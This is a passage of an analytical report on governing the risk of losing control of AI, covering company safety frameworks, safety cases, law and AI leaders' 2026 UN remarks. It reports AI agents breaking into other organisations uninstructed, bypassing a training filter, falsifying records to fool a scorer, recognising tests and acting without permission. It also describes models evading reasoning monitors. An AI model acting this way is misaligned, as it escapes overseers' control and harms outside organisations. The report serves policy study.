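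- A model could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic extends the same protections to more uses and advises governments on early detection.
- People rely heavily on an AI system that has wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Anthropic reports on the system's capabilities, its propensities and how the company monitors it.
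- A model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or automated research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work, search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and have at least one outside expert review its published findings.

The third threshold comes closest to active loss of control. It depends on both what a model can do and where people use it, so the same model might cross it inside an AI company but not in a shop. The fourth is relevant to both risks. Anthropic recommends that, once a model reaches this threshold, every leading developer have controls strong enough to stop its own chief executive from misusing its models. Anthropic's list has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

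OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements and also keeps an older policy, the Preparedness Framework. The new framework uses the EU Code of Practice's looser sense of loss of control.

OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for loss of control. A first-tier model can complete complicated tasks, but deceives people only in narrow situations that strongly prompt it to. A second-tier model works about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. A third-tier model surpasses the best experts, and monitoring can no longer reliably tell whether it is escaping human control.

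These tiers are defined almost entirely by what a model can do. The third is also hard to confirm, because a company could not rely on its monitors to show that a model had evaded them. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". Its general rule is not to release a model whose remaining risk is too high, and it may treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out.

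Google DeepMind carries out its strategy against misuse through its Frontier Safety Framework. Stix and colleagues note that the company has also committed to assessing abilities that a model could use to "undermine human control". *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes a passage saying that when a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. The company's own committees therefore decide the response, which is not fixed in advance.

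Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control. Meta said it would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled one of its catastrophic scenarios if it could not reduce the risk. Meta has since published a new framework. xAI's framework of August 2025 covered loss of control and set a numerical limit. To be deployed, a model had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to contradict what they otherwise treat as true. Outsiders can easily check such a limit, but this one allowed a model to lie almost half the time.

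### The pause that Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

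The new policy argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops development while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still has two commitments about models that have crossed the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither applies in a close race against a careless competitor, the situation that prompted the change. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

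The person who led the rewrite defended it in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work, but also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments could be trusted.

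Anthropic is right that one company's pause may achieve little, but every competitor can make the same argument, and no company will stop first if each waits for the others. Anthropic's preferred solution is for outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all leading developers.

Companies can still pause without waiting for one another. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced the suspension in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI took this costly step only after its agents had attacked another company.

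### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Anthropic's framework came first with 34 per cent, two months before the company dropped its pause commitment. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere came last with 8 per cent.

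Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would score 54 per cent. That is three times the median, so companies could do much better by copying one another, but it is still well short of fully meeting the criteria.

One assessment of 12 companies' policies found the measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", because the companies mostly described open research questions instead of safeguards. All 12 scored below 25 per cent for how well they stated how much risk they would accept. Many reserved the right to decide later, using phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like a pause.

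Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written commitments, not what they actually do, so a company with a low score may still take precautions it never promised. The criteria also follow a model of risk management that one co-author had helped develop, and another group might have weighted them differently. Still, outsiders can hold a company to a commitment only if it is specific enough for them to tell whether the company has broken it.

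### Making the case before training

Requiring a safety case is one way to make a company commit itself. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. For AI, Stelling and colleagues describe three usual arguments: the model cannot do the harm, the safeguards would stop it, or the model is unlikely to try. The third applies only to loss of control, because a safety case for misuse has to assume that somebody will try.

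OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Making the safety case during training, rather than waiting until release, makes sense for loss of control because the agents in July did their damage before any release.

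*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Someone outside the team that wrote the case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a high-priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings.

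By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company relies more on containment during training, when it knows less about a model's alignment, and more on alignment once the model has wider access.

An individual veto is a stronger check than a committee vote, because one worried person can stop a run. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model. Anthropic's policy also warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind a safety case. Reviewers would then have to consider whether a system had tampered with the evidence about itself, a problem aircraft makers don't face.

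### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice lists loss of control as a separate systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by signing the Code and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria. In July 2025, Meta declined to sign, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the provisions on loss of control.

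California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework, including for models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

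Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face break-in would not have qualified on that ground. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This requirement may or may not cover agents that falsified records to fool an automated scorer.

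The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in 2025 by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI systems and estimate the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control. Developers would have to take part before deploying a system. The bill has no legal force unless Congress passes it.

Its definition of loss of control, which Stix and colleagues quote, includes cases where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming" or operates beyond the scope its operators intended. The retailer's agent did both. Read literally, the definition might also cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when the user asked for 200. An estimate of the likelihood of "loss of control" would mean little if it counted chatbots that exceed a word limit together with systems that disable their own monitors.

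### Responding when prevention fails

After someone misuses AI, a company can ban the accounts involved and the police can look for the people behind them. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers what to do when nobody is behind the incident. He adopts the strict definition of loss of control from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and starts from its distinction between control that is extremely costly to regain and control that is impossible to regain. Governments can plan a response to the first kind of loss, but they can only prepare for the permanent kind beforehand, by making essential systems harder for an AI to take over.

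His plans depend on whether the AI system is working against the people trying to stop it. If it is not, as when many automated systems react to one another too fast for people to follow, he recommends circuit-breakers. These act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt share trading when prices fall too quickly. OpenAI's automatic pause applies the same idea on a small scale.

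Gruetzemacher recommends planning a series of increasingly severe steps against a system that resists. Responders might begin by isolating one system, then disconnect networks or data centres, and in the worst case shut down power supplies. Each step needs approval at a higher level and stays in force until responders confirm that it worked. They must also remove the threat before restoring services, because a surviving copy could start again. Shutting down power could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people, so a false alarm might cause a catastrophe.

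Circuit-breakers, which turn a system off automatically, suit sudden failures better than slow ones. Gruetzemacher also counts gradual dependence on AI as a non-adversarial loss of control, but a circuit-breaker would not help the benefits office, where turning the system off stops the payments. His framework leaves out detection, which was the main problem in July.

### No agreed measure of propensity

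Casper and Mindermann call the assessment of loss-of-control risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Researchers can test some parts of the risk, such as whether a model copies itself or resists shutdown under particular conditions. The Singapore Consensus treats such results as early evidence about single abilities, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. It also includes cases that no test of a model's own tendencies would settle, such as people deliberately releasing highly autonomous agents or institutions gradually handing over their influence to AI.

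Tests of propensity are less mature than tests of ability. Apollo Research found that a Claude 4.6 model recognised its tests so often that they could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Even without that problem, rare behaviour is hard to rule out. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 3,000 independent tests is

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05.$$

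A developer that saw no misbehaviour in 3,000 tests could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. A company running a million similar tasks a day might still have up to 1,000 cases of misbehaviour among them. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real work, which is least certain for rare, high-stakes situations.

Developers sometimes act on what they find. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to go ahead without permission, according to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This was a sensible decision about propensity. But the reported standard was a comparison with the previous model, which would let through any model no worse than the last, even if the last was bad.

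The EU's Code asks developers to consider propensities such as power-seeking, and Anthropic's policy calls for evidence that a model lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage. Neither specifies how to test for these propensities or what rate of misbehaviour would be too high. Two developers could therefore get the same results from the same model, make opposite decisions about releasing it, and both claim to have followed the rules.

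## How the leaders of AI companies describe the danger

Dario Amodei told the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026 that he wants countries to agree on how to test AI models for both misuse and loss of control. France had called the meeting, and the other speakers included Sam Altman, Hugging Face's chief executive Clément Delangue, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

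The Council had already heard of these dangers in a September 2025 debate, when one speaker listed loss of human control, malicious use and concentration of power, according to the United Nations' summary. By the 2026 meeting, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real organisations, including Delangue's.

### Two ways it could go very badly

Altman saw two ways AI progress could go very badly. The first was that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He explained that AI might move "so fast that people can no longer follow what's happening or intervene when needed" (The New Republic, *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”*).

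Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) paraphrases Altman as saying that AI could outpace institutions and make decisions people could no longer understand or control. People could lose oversight in this way without any system resisting them. The paraphrase combines speed with a lack of understanding, but these problems can occur separately. A trading program may act in a thousandth of a second for reasons that anyone can reconstruct the next day. A government might spend a year considering an AI system's advice on pensions and still not follow the reasoning.

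Losing control of the future is also different from losing control of an AI system. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company without being told to, but the future of humanity was not at stake. People could also lose control of the future even if every off switch still worked, as in the benefits office.

Altman's second fear was concentration of power. He said no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to "impose their worldview on everyone else". He added that a company or country that thinks only it can be trusted with AI can use that belief to justify almost anything. The remark applies to AI companies, which often justify building dangerous technology by saying that less careful people would otherwise build it first.

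Amodei divided the dangers differently. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him on terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, which is misuse, and on "model capabilities accelerating beyond developers' ability to control them", which is loss of control. He was clearer than Altman about who would lose control, but like Altman, he did not say whether the systems would resist their developers or the developers would fail to keep up.

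Amodei and Altman both worried about people using AI to do harm. Amodei's example was a terrorist who gains an ability that only states used to have, and Altman's was someone already powerful who gains more power. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* lists these two dangers and loss of control as three global threats.

### What they asked for

Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*. He also wanted states to be able to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments, and to notify one another of serious incidents. The ban would probably be the easiest of these to agree on and might change the least. The Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited the weapons themselves since 1975, but it has no inspectors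 to check compliance.

Shared tests are easier to imagine for misuse than for loss of control. Two governments could ask a model the same questions about pathogens and compare its answers, but researchers have no agreed measure of a model's propensity to undermine human control.

Altman asked for international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Such channels might have helped with the Australian Medicare portal, where the government learned of an agent's access 12 weeks late. They would help less with the gradual dependence Altman has also described, because it may never produce an incident to report.

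He also told the Council that the industry "must not accept too much technological risk" merely because the benefits are so great, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). He didn't say how much risk would be too much. He described alignment as the task of keeping AI systems under human control, having them reflect human values, and helping people guide the future. That is much broader than getting a system to pursue what its developers intend, since people could still depend too much on a system that does so.

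### From one sentence to three fears

In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio also signed it. The statement did not specify a mechanism, probability or date, so people who feared an engineered virus and people who feared a machine that resists shutdown could both sign it. This helped the organisers gather a broad group of signatories, but governments could not learn from the statement what they needed to prevent.

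In a public statement for a summit in Paris in February 2025, Anthropic distinguished misuse by people outside governments, such as making chemical or biological weapons, from the "autonomous risks" of powerful AI. It said its research had found models deceiving their users and pursuing unintended goals even after training that seemed harmless.

In July 2025, Altman described three frightening possibilities at a Federal Reserve conference in Washington. In the first, a hostile person or state gets superintelligent AI before others can defend themselves and uses it to design a biological weapon or take down a power grid. The second is the loss of control familiar from science fiction, in which a system refuses to let people switch it off. Altman said he worried less about this than about the first, though it would be grave if it happened.

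In the third scenario, AI systems take over by accident, without rebelling. They become so useful, and so much harder to understand than human advisers, that people have to rely on them. Altman imagined a president who can't understand a model's recommendation but can't do better than follow it. He also mentioned young people who felt unable to make any decision without consulting ChatGPT. This dependence corresponds closely to passive loss of control.

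At the same event, Altman compared AI to the transistor, which quickly became part of almost everything, according to News From The States. He meant the comparison to be hopeful, but it also illustrates his third fear, because nobody could remove every transistor from a modern economy without stopping it.

At the Security Council, Altman partly rearranged these three fears into two categories. He replaced the hostile state or criminal with anyone who gains too much power, including a company like his own. He had told an interviewer in August that he feared a handful of companies or people would control AI and nobody else would have a say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). He combined his other two fears, resistance and dependence, into one warning about losing control of the future, which he attributed mainly to the speed of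 AI development. Combining them loses a useful distinction, because slower development would give developers more time to find a system that resists but would not by itself stop people from relying on one that doesn't.

### Amodei's essays

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, has separate sections on AI systems that act on their own, people who use AI for destruction and people who use it to seize power. It then turns to economic disruption and the indirect effects of rapid change. In the first of these sections, Amodei is concerned with systems that resist human control. He thinks training is unpredictable enough to produce some dangerous systems, though he does not accept that it must produce ones that seek power.

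Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether it had the maturity to use it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). He also distanced himself from "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and often used exaggerated language. The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026) quotes his judgement that people were "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than in 2023. Fortune noted that headlines had focused instead on his prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would disappear within one to five years.

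In June, Amodei wrote about the speed of government in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing legislators to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. His point resembles Altman's about institutions, but he added a specific proposal. Outside organisations would have to test new models for several kinds of risk, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the government could block a model whose risks were unacceptable, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. He thought that the cyber risks were already real and that biological risks "may soon follow" (quoted in The Free Press Journal).

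His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, focuses on AI systems that help build their successors, a process he thought was starting across the industry. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, having the companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

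### Probabilities and dates

Few company leaders put a number on the danger, but Amodei has. On the podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show* in 2023, he estimated a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation, whether from faults in the AI itself or from misuse by people, organisations or states. At an Axios event in September 2025, he gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly".

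Such a total doesn't show how likely he thinks loss of control is. If each catastrophe had only one cause, the 25 per cent could be 20 for misuse and 5 for loss of control, or the reverse. A government that believed the first split might spend most of its effort on guarding pathogens and vetting customers, while one that believed the second would have more reason to inspect models before the companies' own staff used them.

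Hassabis has declined to give a probability because a number would suggest more precision than anyone has. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that the risk was certainly above zero and probably not negligible. Altman gave no probability in either of his two warnings at the Council. Leaving it out may be more honest than giving an unsupported figure, but it makes his view hard to test or compare with others'.

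In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. Such an event might come before a loss of control, but the forecast covers only what AI will be able to do, not whether anyone would let it build a successor or whether that successor would be dangerous.

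Amodei's dates are also about capability. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, he told the Council that AI had gone in four years from barely writing a line of code to writing most of Anthropic's code, and that another year or two of progress, perhaps less, would be enough to produce a "country of geniuses". In 2025, he thought such systems might arrive in 2026 or 2027. The newer forecast runs to September 2028, so the end of his range is now a little later, but an arrival at the start of it would still fit his 2025 forecast.

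### The charge of self-interest

When the leader of an AI company warns that its product might threaten humanity, he also suggests to investors that the product is powerful, and critics have long suspected that this is the purpose. Amodei's remarks at the Council gave that suspicion some support. Immediately after warning that badly managed AI could endanger humanity, he said Anthropic believed it had the industry's best record of preventing such risks. A government official could reasonably take that as a recommendation to buy from Anthropic.

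Some critics also suspect that the companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. If mandatory tests cost $10 million per model, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it on testing one model, while a start-up with $5 million in the bank could not release a model at all. In 2023 Yann LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying that would leave a few companies in control of AI. When Anthropic published its report on the GTG-1002 spying campaign in 2025, he again suspected an attempt to get open models regulated out of existence.

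The Trump administration made a similar charge in October 2025, when David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture regulators. Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the company shared the administration's goals and would stand up for the policies it thought right. He ended by quoting the vice president's view that AI would probably both help and hurt people, which he said perfectly captured Anthropic's own view.

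The argument about smaller rivals is a good reason to examine how a rule is drafted but a weaker reason to have no rule, because legislators can exempt small firms, as California did in SB 53. A government with the power to block dangerous models could also use that power against Anthropic.

Sam Altman wrote in 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI and had a chatbot to sell, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That makes it less likely that he invented the fear to advertise his products, though he may use it that way now. A warning can also be true even if the person giving it profits from it.

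Bengio told the Council that he understood the distrust, but that many independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. He is right that the companies did not make the incidents up, though OpenAI had set limits on one of the main outside investigations. LeCun and Bengio disagree about whether something far worse will follow, and a person can doubt that it will while accepting every detail of the break-in.

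### Control in too few hands

Yann LeCun thinks that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has also argued that intelligence does not make a system want to dominate, and that people have this drive because they evolved as social animals. If he is right about both, an AI takeover is remote. Meanwhile, people already get more and more of their information through assistants that a few companies build, and those companies could decide what billions of people read.

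The first of these claims is only partly reassuring. OpenAI's agents did not need human-level intelligence in every respect to break into Hugging Face, and researchers might find another path. The second is a fair reply to the idea that an AI system would want power for its own sake, but Omohundro and Bostrom argued that it might seek power as a means to some other goal. LeCun also has an interest in the matter, because he has since co-founded a company that works on a different kind of AI.

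His third point is partly shared by Altman, and Delangue made a version of it at the Council. Delangue thinks the greatest danger is an unequal distribution of powerful AI, whether between attackers and defenders, large companies and everyone else, or strong and weak states. He also complained that some coverage frightens the public needlessly by describing AI in human terms and illustrating it with science fiction pictures.

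Delangue had a concrete example of unequal access. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Hugging Face defended itself in July with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Safeguards meant to stop criminals had hindered a victim. Delangue concluded that the world needs open-source AI "more than ever". His company distributes open models, so he too had a commercial interest in his recommendation, but the difficulty he described was real.

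Spreading AI widely reduces concentration of power and may help defenders. But it could make loss of control harder to reverse, because a developer can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Anyone who considers centralised control the greater danger may accept that risk. LeCun's ranking of the two dangers therefore matters in practice, even though he and Altman both want to avoid a future in which a few companies decide everything.

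### Whether the companies are trapped in a race

Companies often say they can't slow down because their competitors would overtake them. Bengio rejected this, telling the Council that the race was the product of "choices made by the companies themselves" and that everyone loses in it. He added that the companies, which have said they would slow down if they could, are able to do so.

Altman agreed with him that day. He said OpenAI did not believe it was locked in a race, and that it had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. Bengio's criticism applies more to Anthropic, which in February had given up its commitment to pause, partly because of competition.

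A simple game shows how both sides could be right. Suppose that two companies can each go slowly or race, and that the following invented numbers stand for how well each does:

| | The other goes slowly | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each if neither had raced. Each company chooses freely, as Bengio says, but the companies are also right that neither can end the race by choosing differently. Only an outside rule or a binding agreement would help.

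Suppose that a company that races alone gets 2 instead of 4, because the system it builds in haste may turn against it. If its competitor goes slowly, the company then does best by going slowly too, which gets it 3 instead of 2. Each company still needs assurance that the other isn't secretly racing, but neither needs to be forced to go slowly. The evaluators Amodei proposes placing inside the companies could provide some of that assurance.

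AI companies' incentives to race depend partly on which danger they face. When a criminal misuses a model, strangers usually suffer most of the harm, but a developer that loses control of its own system may be among the first victims, as OpenAI was in July when its agents attacked its research network. A company that took loss of control seriously would therefore have a selfish reason to slow down, which misuse does not give it. It might still race if it thought the danger was small, or if it trusted itself to handle it better than its competitors would.

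Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has suggested that a company can act alone and that the industry does not need to slow down together. In September 2026, he gave the example of Meta delaying one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). But delaying a launch mainly protects people outside the company, and does less about a system that causes trouble while the company's own staff are training or using it.

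### Pauses and withheld releases

Altman was right that OpenAI had slowed down before. It had suspended some training in August, after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic halted outside security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These pauses were short. OpenAI resumed work on its largest planned training run on 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

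OpenAI paused again within two days of Altman's speech, this time stopping all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got around a filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

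OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the best evidence that the leaders' warnings are more than advertising, because OpenAI gave up a finished product over loss of control and not only misuse. A sceptic could answer that a model that ignores its instructions would also have been a poor product.

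The company made each of these decisions itself, after its own systems had misbehaved or failed a test. None of them slowed the company down before anything had gone wrong, which pacing the frontier would seem to require.

ABC News noted that both companies had also released new models in the week before the briefing, after their leaders had called for the industry to pace itself. Anthropic released its model the day before Amodei spoke. This does not strictly contradict his promise to "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe, because Anthropic may have judged the new model safe. But Altman's first fear was that AI would move too fast for people to follow, and institutions will still fall behind if models keep arriving at the same pace, even if every model passes its tests.

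Amodei's promise also goes further than Anthropic's written policy, which does not commit the company to delay in a close race against a careless competitor. It is harder to hold Anthropic to a sentence in a speech than to a published commitment, and the company has already withdrawn one published commitment. OpenAI still aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). Such a system could bring forward the cures that Altman told the Council about, but it could also speed up the progress that he said people might be unable to follow.

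### Asking governments to decide

The leaders' most consistent message in 2026 was that they should not make these decisions alone. In June, Altman told G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). At the Council, he said that San Francisco labs could not make the most important choices by themselves if AI was to be democratic.

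Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the first large backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that has opposed candidates who want strict state laws on AI. He gave the money personally, and someone can oppose a patchwork of state laws while favouring national or global ones. Still, the donation may lead governments to wonder which specific rules OpenAI's leaders would accept.

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, accepted the executives' account of the danger and told the Council that they could not be left to prevent disaster alone. He said Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency responses and cooperation across borders.

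The United States refused. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI's development or to create new global institutions. He also argued that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", and wanted each country to build its own expertise first. More expertise would help, but the developers do not fully understand their models either, so his principle, taken literally, would rule out their governing the technology too.

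Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a six-month pause in 2023, thought the speeches fell short for a different reason. In *Statement* (2026), he welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. Bengio had proposed some to the Council. He wanted developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy, and governments to license frontier AI and require liability insurance, as they do in other dangerous industries.

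Six days after the briefing, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Bengio had told the Council that the companies were able to slow down but that "we shouldn't count on it."
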